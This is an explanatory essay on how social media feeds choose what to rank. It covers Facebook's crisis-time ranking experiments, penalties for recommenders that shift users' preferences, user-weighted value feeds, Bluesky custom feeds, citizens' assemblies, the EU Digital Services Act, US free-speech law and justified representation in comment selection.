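Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a leaked staff note, proposed testing this method and two others in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States. One of the others slowed posts that were moving quickly from person to person. The other applied the 2020 cut in downstream MSI (the points for predicted resharing) to all subjects. The plan was to apply the changes to 3% of users for a month and compare those users with another 1%. Staff wrote that demoting long chains of reshares had already reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and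 Ethiopia, but the note contains no results from the new test.

Slowing all reshares also slows true warnings, such as a message that gunmen have blocked a road. Meta's *How We Adapt Our Systems In Response To Heightened Risk* acknowledges that temporary measures can limit harmless or even helpful content.

### Keeping preferences from shifting

Preference stability concerns how a recommender changes what its users like. A system trained to maximise engagement over months can succeed by learning people's preferences, but also by shifting those preferences towards whatever is easiest to supply. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to detect and discourage such shifts.

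They first train a model on people's past choices to predict how preferences change as people use a feed. They then simulate how a new recommender would change those preferences before its release. Finally, they compare the predicted changes with two baselines, which they call "safe shifts": the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would develop if a recommender chose items at random, which they call "natural" shifts.

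The training objective rewards items that would interest the user under all three sets of preferences:

score = current interest + v₁ × initial interest + v₂ × interest after a random feed

The designer chooses the weights v₁ and v₂. Suppose both are 1, and someone has learned from months of recommendations to enjoy insults about politicians.

| | Insulting clip | Report on the city budget |
|---|---|---|
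| Current interest | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Initial interest | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Interest after a random feed | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Total | 1.4 | 1.7 |

An ordinary engagement ranker would choose the clip, while the penalised one would choose the report.

Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users. The recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed their preferences towards one spot, and the penalty kept them much closer to both baselines. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but in their results engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. When they trained the recommenders on their learned model of users instead of the true one, it fell by about 14%.

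No real people took part in the simulation, which the researchers designed to reward manipulating preferences. It shows that the penalty can work when manipulation occurs, but not how often real recommenders manipulate preferences.

Choosing a baseline is difficult even in theory. A penalty for moving people away from their initial preferences would count against a feed that helped someone overcome a prejudice or discover an interest in science. An earlier recommender may also have produced those preferences. Carroll and colleagues call initial preferences a "very crude" baseline and do not want a system that tries to keep people the same.

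A random feed allows users' preferences to change, but how they change depends on the pool of posts. If 80% of the posts on a service praise the government, most posts in a random feed will too, and the preferences that result will count as natural. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare users with people who could consider all available content and decide freely how to change, but no such people exist. So they treat a large departure from the baselines as a reason to investigate, and accept that the penalty will sometimes discourage harmless changes.

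### Calm and silence look alike

Measures of public order and crisis calm are both flawed because hostile posts can decline for several reasons. People may have settled their dispute, moved to a private chat or become afraid to speak, or a ranker may have hidden the posts. Facebook's measure of incitement had returned to normal a month before the attack on the Capitol.

The decision to lift emergency measures can be circular. Meta's policy is to turn off a measure when signals return to normal and the company judges that the risk has subsided. But if the measure itself reduced the number of violent posts, those signals can look normal while the danger remains. A company would need outside evidence, such as reports from local groups, before concluding that the danger has passed.

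Counts of unrest have the opposite problem, because they can rise when people protest peacefully. Suppose a country has 100 peaceful marches and 5 riots one year, then 20 marches and 10 riots the next. Total unrest falls by 71%, from 105 events to 30, but riots double. A ranker rewarded for reducing the total would do well by hiding announcements of marches. Facebook used conflict-event data to help identify countries at risk, though there is no sign that it trained a ranker on such a total. Separating peaceful events from violent ones would fix the count, but a government could still call a peaceful march a threat.

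The case for acting to prevent violence is still strong. In 2014 a rumour spread on Facebook that two Muslim men in Mandalay, Myanmar, had raped a Buddhist woman. A mob gathered outside a teashop, and two people died in the fighting that followed. Slowing such a rumour for a few hours could give police and journalists time to check it. Some harmless posts would be slowed too, but most of the people who wrote them would lose little by comparison.

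That argument is strongest for short measures with a clear trigger and a published end date. It is weaker for permanent controls, or where the authorities are a source of the danger. Myanmar's military used Facebook to stir up violence, then restricted access to the platform to prevent opposition to its coup.

### Making conflict constructive

In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Jonathan Stray, Ravi Iyer and the peacebuilding specialist Helena Puig Larrauri argue that platforms should not try to eliminate conflict. Societies need conflict to correct injustices and hold powerful people to account, and they call suppressing all of it "authoritarian pacification". They want platforms to encourage constructive conflict, in which opponents fight over issues but recognise each other's right to do so. In destructive conflict, people come to see their opponents as enemies without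 dignity, and the original issue may stop mattering.

The essay proposes starting long before a crisis. Rules against hate speech miss much of what leads to violence, such as frightening stories about a threat to children, and removing posts does not resolve the grievances behind them. The essay recommends giving less weight to comments, shares and time spent on sensitive subjects, collecting better feedback from users and promoting bridging content. It also suggests making people earn some trust before they can reach many strangers, and supporting mediators who work online.

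The best evidence offered for reducing engagement weights comes from Facebook. When the company removed predicted comments and shares from its ranking of political posts, angry reactions fell by more than half, while visits fell by only 0.18%. Bullying and inaccurate information also declined. This is encouraging, but angry reactions would also fall if people saw less political content, so the drop does not show that political arguments became more constructive.

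Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri acknowledge that no standard measure yet separates constructive conflict from destructive conflict. They suggest combining data on posts with surveys on topics such as dehumanisation and support for violence, using measures that outside groups have publicly agreed on. They also warn that making any such measure a strong ranking objective would expose it to Goodhart's law. Constructive conflict is a better target than calm because a peaceful protest would not count as a failure.

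### Evidence about violence itself

Company experiments give fairly good evidence that ranking changes can reduce the spread of some harmful posts, but none of the studies described here shows that a ranking change prevented violence. The five rankers tested on Facebook, X and Reddit had no significant effect even on users' support for partisan violence.

Facebook's proposed test in high-risk countries could not have settled the question either. It would have changed the feeds of individuals scattered across each country, but a riot depends on many people in one place. Researchers would need to assign whole districts to different rankings. Suppose they had 100 districts, each with a 4% chance of a riot in any month, and the new ranking halved that chance in 50 of them. After a month they would expect one riot in those districts and two in the others, and they could learn almost nothing from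 so few. After a year, with the company's emergency measures running throughout, they would expect 12 and 24, barely enough to rule out chance even if riots never spread between districts.

An easier step would be to publish the dates and settings of all 63 measures from 2020. Facebook gave the committee a full list, but outside researchers still have only a partial one.

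## Who decides what a healthy feed is

Experiments can show how a ranking objective affects people, but they can't show whether two degrees of extra warmth towards the other party is worth making users lonelier or protests less visible. Somebody has to make that judgement, and it could be the company or its owner, each user, researchers, the affected public or the state.

### The company and its owner

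On most platforms the company decides, which is practical because its engineers have the data, can test a change within days and can undo it if it goes badly. A company can also give its platform a character that would be hard to prescribe by law. *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* (Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, 2023) notes that TikTok wants to be "the last happy corner of the internet", which can mean demoting politics, and that Meta's Threads has said amplifying politics is not its goal.

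Sometimes one person makes the decision. In 2020, Mark Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, approved Facebook's boost for high-quality news without giving users a say.

A company answers to its owners, advertisers and regulators, but many of the people its ranking affects have no power over it. A user who objects can leave, but loses friends' posts and contacts built up over years. Someone whose neighbours have read a false rumour about them may not have an account at all, so they can't object by leaving. Bernstein and colleagues also describe how companies judge ranking changes mainly by whether people keep coming back, so a goal that reduces visits is harder to adopt even if executives believe in it.

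### Letting users set the weights

Giving each user the decision avoids imposing one idea of a good feed on everyone. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, presented at CHI in 2026, Farnaz Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let people rank posts from their own X feeds by the 19 values on Schwartz's list. A language model, GPT-4o, labels each post from 0 to 6 for every value. A 0 means that the post does not support the value, and a 6 means that it supports it strongly. The user gives each value a weight between −1 (show less) and 1 (show more). The score is then

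score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

where each v is a label and each w is the user's weight for that value. Posts with equal scores stay in X's original order.

Suppose a user sets caring to 1, tradition to 0.5 and wealth to −1, and leaves the rest at 0. A post about a village fundraiser, labelled 5 for caring, 2 for tradition and 0 for wealth, scores 5 + 1 − 0 = 6. A post showing off a grandfather's gold watch, labelled 1 for caring, 4 for tradition and 5 for wealth, scores 1 + 2 − 5 = −2.

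The labels don't distinguish posts that oppose a value from posts that have nothing to do with it. A post that mocks tradition gets a 0 for tradition, and so does a football result. Raising the weight on tradition therefore lifts posts that support it but doesn't separate attacks on it from unrelated posts. Within these limits, the model labels posts about as well as people do. Its labels were 0.95 points from the average human rating, while a typical annotator's were 1.07 points from the average of the others.

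Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the feeds they had asked for. In the first experiment, 141 Americans completed a survey of their values. The researchers then ranked posts by one of each person's top values and showed the result beside X's own ranking, without saying which was which. Participants picked the right feed in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They were right in 89.7% of trials for caring but only 47.1% for "interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting or harming others.

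In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one. Moving still more sliders made little difference. The drop is tentative because the researchers had not planned to compare one slider with several, and their planned test for a steady decline was not significant.

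They also compared the new order with X's for the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders. On average, the two rankings put about 53% of pairs of posts in the same order and 47% in opposite orders (Kendall's tau of 0.06). The researchers conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see.

That goes a little too far, because sorting the posts alphabetically would also give a tau near zero. The posts had also already passed X's engagement filter, which may hide some of what the two rankings have in common. The result does show that the sliders changed the feed a great deal. The finding that X's algorithm slightly favours values its users care less about is more direct evidence of a mismatch. Neither experiment lasted beyond a single session, so nobody knows whether people would keep using a feed like this.

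### When other people bear the cost

Individual choice works well when the person choosing bears the consequences. Suppose that 950 of a town's 1,000 residents choose calm feeds and 50 choose one full of rumours about a local refugee hostel. All 1,000 may be satisfied with what they read, but the people in the hostel bear the risk from the rumours and can't reduce it by changing their own feed settings.

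The people whose hostility does the most harm are probably the least likely to choose a feed that reduces it. A bridging feed that only conciliatory people select would do little to improve relations between the parties.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues worry that users might shut out everything they disagree with. They suggest limiting how far anyone can move a value from its usual level among other users, so that nobody could silence a competing value completely. Another option is to mix in posts that express opposing values but still have broad appeal. Both would help, but someone other than the user would have to set the limit or choose the mix.

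### Feeds that anyone can build

Most people won't want to adjust 19 sliders, but they might pick a feed someone else has built. Bluesky has allowed this since 2023. When a user opens a custom feed, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to software run by the feed's creator, which returns a ranked list of posts. Bluesky places no constraints on the list, according to *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a feed that recommends academic papers.

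The result so far is many small feeds. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) examines 88,302 custom feeds, counting the users who had liked a feed as its subscribers. Among the 49,069 feeds with at least one subscriber, the median was three, and only 121 had more than 1,000.

Most feeds work by matching keywords or hashtags. This lets users choose a subject, such as gardening or board games, but doesn't rank posts by how they treat it. More ambitious objectives take skill and money. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 24 feed creators, of whom only three had built their own software and almost all worked unpaid. The creator of one of Bluesky's largest news feeds estimated that advertising had brought in $2,000 to $3,000 in a year, and gave about half of it away. The developer of a tool that hosts thousands of feeds said that donations no longer covered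 the cost of the servers.

Bluesky also influences what people choose. Creators complained that the app hardly mentions custom feeds to new users, and one said its feed directory had shown the same top feeds for two years. Bluesky's own Discover feed long had data on clicks and views that outside developers lacked, though the company has begun to share it.

While Zhou and colleagues were finishing their study, a personalised feed called "For You" became the most-liked custom feed on Bluesky. A free choice of feeds did not lead most users to abandon personalised ranking, perhaps because they like it or because they never found the other feeds. But users who dislike a feed creator's decisions can switch to another feed without losing any contacts, which Facebook's users can't do.

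### Researchers and the word "antidemocratic"

Bernstein and colleagues propose giving a larger role to social scientists, who have spent decades working out how to measure things like trust, well-being and support for violence. Language models would score posts by many more of these measures, as they did in the experiments on antidemocratic attitudes, and any platform could use a shared library of the tested ones.

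The details matter, as one of the published prompts illustrates. It asks the model to rate a post's support for partisan violence from 1 to 3:

- A post gets a 1 if it has no support for violence, no partisan name-calling and no emotion or exaggeration.
- It gets a 2 if it has name-calling, emotion or exaggeration but no support for violence.
- It gets a 3 if it supports violence, calls opponents names and is also emotional or exaggerated.

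The violence scale has no rating that fits a post calmly recommending violence, yet a post that only calls the other party clowns gets a 2. The scale therefore partly measures rudeness, although a better prompt could fix that.

Rewording won't make every part of "antidemocratic" impartial. Most people could agree on whether a post endorses beating up campaign workers. But scoring "support for undemocratic candidates" requires first deciding which candidates are undemocratic, and that may be what an election is about. Scoring "biased evaluation of politicized facts" similarly requires deciding what the facts are. "Opposition to bipartisanship" can be a matter of principle, as when a voter refuses any compromise on civil rights.

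High agreement among annotators doesn't remove this problem, because people who follow the same slanted definition will agree with each other. A useful check would be to swap the party names in otherwise identical posts and see whether the scores change. If they did, the model would be biased. Even if the model treated the same words equally, the question about candidates would remain.

Bernstein and colleagues ask who should settle disagreements about values in a divided society, and note that an algorithm that demotes probable disinformation may also demote content that part of the population trusts and wants. Their best argument is that an explicit measure is easier to dispute. Anyone can read a definition of partisan violence and object to it, whereas the values implied by giving a reply 27 times the weight of a like are hard to see. That is a good reason to have researchers write and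 test the measures, but it doesn't give them special authority to decide how much civility is worth compared with, say, the reach of a protest.

### Asking a sample of the public

A citizens' assembly brings together ordinary people, chosen partly by lot to resemble the population, to hear from experts and agree on recommendations. Meta tried something similar on a question about ranking, working with the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT). BIT held three online assemblies with more than 250 Facebook users from five countries. Over three days, participants considered what Meta should do about climate posts that may mislead people but contain no claim a fact-checker could call false. They could recommend informing users, reducing the posts' spread, banning the posts or doing nothing.

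All three assemblies preferred informing users, for example with labels. Participants generally opposed demoting the posts, the usual remedy in the ranking experiments, because they thought it would reduce discussion of the subject. They might have voted differently had they been better informed. BIT acknowledged that it had not told them how well each option was likely to work, and that some of them struggled to tell misleading posts from false ones.

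Meta was free to ignore the vote. It later said it had used the lessons in its continuing work, including a tool for finding climate information and a page explaining its policy. These fit the preference for informing people, but Meta might have created them without any assemblies. A far larger forum on bullying in virtual reality followed, with more than 6,300 people from 32 countries, according to Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Meta's *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) had described the forum's recommendations as "non-binding" in advance.

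In Germany, an assembly of 120 people took a different view of demotion in 2024. According to Mehr Demokratie's *recommendations against disinformation*, it asked that algorithms stop spreading content that shows signs of disinformation. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the Bertelsmann Stiftung, which organised the German assembly, had it define disinformation as deliberate manipulation, while Meta's users also considered sincere doubts. But the results show how much depends on the question, which the organisers choose.

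The German interior ministry agreed to receive the recommendations and use them in its strategy, but it remained free to choose which ones to adopt. By February 2026, the authorities had wholly or partly carried out 15 of the 28 proposed measures. The measures ranged from school lessons to labels for AI-generated content, so this respectable record is weak evidence that an assembly can change a ranking formula.

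Canada's assembly was less successful. In 2020, 42 randomly selected Canadians spent more than 40 hours considering harmful speech and false information online and agreed on 43 recommendations. They wanted platforms to have a legal duty of care to users, overseen by a federal commission. Johnson and MacLeod (2026), who helped run the assembly, report in *That Time When 42 Random Canadians Tried to Fix the Internet* that the government drew heavily on this work for a 2024 bill. The bill died in January 2025 when the prime minister resigned and Parliament was suspended. One member, Fauzia Bajwa, said she did not see how the assembly could force a government to listen.

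None of these bodies had binding power. A company could change that by promising in advance to adopt an assembly's choice among several workable formulas, or at least to test it and publish the results. The company would still have to decide which public to ask. A ranking rule for Facebook affects people in well over a hundred countries, and an assembly in one of them has no obvious right to decide for the rest.

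### What the Digital Services Act requires

Governments can impose legal duties on companies. The European Union's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on services that at least 10% of the EU's population visit each month. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, explains that the companies that run them must assess the "systemic risks" their services and algorithms create, including foreseeable negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes", and take steps to reduce them. They must also pay for independent audits, explain their algorithms to regulators, give researchers access to data and offer users a recommender that does not profile them.

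The Act does not name a ranking objective. A company could try to meet the duty on civic discourse by bridging, reducing toxicity or giving less weight to predicted comments, as long as it could defend the choice. The option without profiling gives users some control, but most people keep the default, as most participants in the 2023 experiment on X had done.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties. After opening an investigation, it may issue a preliminary finding, and it can then adopt a decision and impose a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. A company can avoid a fine by making binding commitments. In its first decision against a company, in December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million over its blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The decision did not concern how X ranks posts.

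In 2026 the Commission turned to the design of feeds:

- In February it made a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design, including endless scrolling, broke the Act. TikTok called this "categorically false", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.
- In July it found against Facebook and Instagram over similar features, including personalised recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026).
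- In November it made another preliminary finding against TikTok, this time over "rabbit holes". Telecompaper's *EU says TikTok feeds failing to protect users' mental health* describes the concern as a feed that shows people more harmful content as they interact with it.

These cases are about compulsive use and mental health, especially among children. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), written for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, also describes the year's enforcement this way. The duty on civic discourse is harder to enforce because the Commission would have to show that a ranking formula damages public debate, and researchers have struggled to measure such effects.

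The vagueness of "civic discourse" is also the main danger in the law. A company facing a fine of 6% of turnover might demote lawful but heated arguments to be safe, and a future Commission might press it to do so. China's rules, which require platforms to promote "positive energy", show how far a state can take control of ranking. The comparison has limits, because EU courts can overrule the Commission and EU law leaves the choice of ranking formula to the company. Still, officials whose re-election or reappointment depends on public debate have an interest in how it goes.

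### Free speech in the United States

An American government would have much less room to act. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The majority reasoned that a platform that selects and orders posts under its own content standards is engaging in speech protected by the First Amendment. A state therefore can't override those choices to create a better balance of views. The court sent both cases back to lower courts without a final ruling on either law.

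On this reasoning, a law that ordered platforms to rank by bridging would probably fail. A law that required them to offer a newest-first feed might have a better chance, since it would not favour any opinion, but a company could still argue that the order of its feed is its own speech. The majority left open whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour, so a company might have a weaker claim to protection for an engagement ranker than for one it designed to promote particular values.

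### How broad agreement can leave people out

The First Amendment limits what a government can do to a platform, but a rule that a company chooses freely can still leave many users with nothing they support. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences into a group decision, can describe this problem.

Suppose that 60 people all approve of the same ten comments and another 40 all approve of a different ten. If a site highlights the ten comments with the most approvals, the 60 get all ten places. A fairer split would give six places to the 60 and four to the 40.

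Bridging can fail in another way. In one example, a site with three red users and three blue users will highlight three of five comments. Each comment's bridging score is the lower of the two groups' approval rates.

| Comment | Who approves | Red approval | Blue approval | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | One red and one blue | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 each |
| D | The other two reds | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
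| E | The other two blues | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |

The same red user and the same blue user approve of A, B and C, which take all three places. The other four users, two-thirds of the total, see nothing they approve of.

*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, by Revel, Milli and colleagues at Meta (2025), uses a condition called justified representation to judge which comments a site highlights. If a site with n users highlights k comments, a group of at least n/k users is large enough to deserve one of the places. The group is cohesive if all its members approve of the same comment. A selection satisfies justified representation if, in every cohesive group of that size, at least one member approves of a highlighted comment.

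In the example, n/k is 6 ÷ 3 = 2. The two reds who like D are a large enough group, and so are the two blues who like E. The site must therefore highlight D, E and one of the other comments, which gives all six users something they approve of. No one has to specify which groups matter, because the software identifies them from the approvals. The condition could protect a religious minority that a ranker based on left and right would miss.

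### What representation costs

The price of justified representation is the best total score without the condition divided by the best total score with it. In the six-user example, the bridging total falls from 1 to 1/3, so the price is 3. Revel and colleagues proved that the price for such a bridging rule can never exceed the number of comments highlighted, which makes this example the worst case.

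Representing everyone lowers the total score much less when users fall into a few cohesive groups. If there are g groups, one comment for each is enough to represent everyone. The site can fill the other k − g of its k places with its highest-scoring comments, which carry at least (k − g)/k of the original total. The original total is therefore at most k/(k − g) times the new one. With eight places and two groups, that is 8/6, or about 1.33 times.

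Revel and colleagues then tried the condition on comments about campus protests from two online consultations with about 300 participants each. For each of ten questions, they selected eight comments twice, once with the condition and once without it. They used a shortcut that first adds widely approved comments until the condition holds, then fills the remaining places by score.

| Ranking rule | Users with nothing they approve of | The same, with the condition | Average price |
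|---|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Approval across left, centre and right | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Jigsaw's scores for constructive text | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

The selections based on Jigsaw's scores already satisfied the condition on all ten questions. Those based on approval across political groups satisfied it on five, and those based on the most approvals on three. Since the Jigsaw selections needed no correction, their price of 1.18 comes entirely from the shortcut. A site could avoid that price by checking whether a selection already satisfies the condition before changing it.

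This appears to improve the rankings with little sacrifice, but nobody in the test saw the new rankings. Participants had also voted on only a few comments each, so the researchers relied on a model's predictions for the rest. A real platform would have to use likes as an imperfect proxy for approval. It would also need to decide whether n counts everyone on the platform or only those who saw the post.

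The guarantee is modest. It can hold even if only one member of a large group approves of anything highlighted, and it gives nothing to a group smaller than n/k. It also covers any cohesive group, whatever its members agree on. If an eighth of the users all approve of the same racist comment, they are entitled to representation among eight highlighted comments, just as a religious minority of that size would be. A platform could remove such comments before applying the rule, but someone would have to decide which ones.
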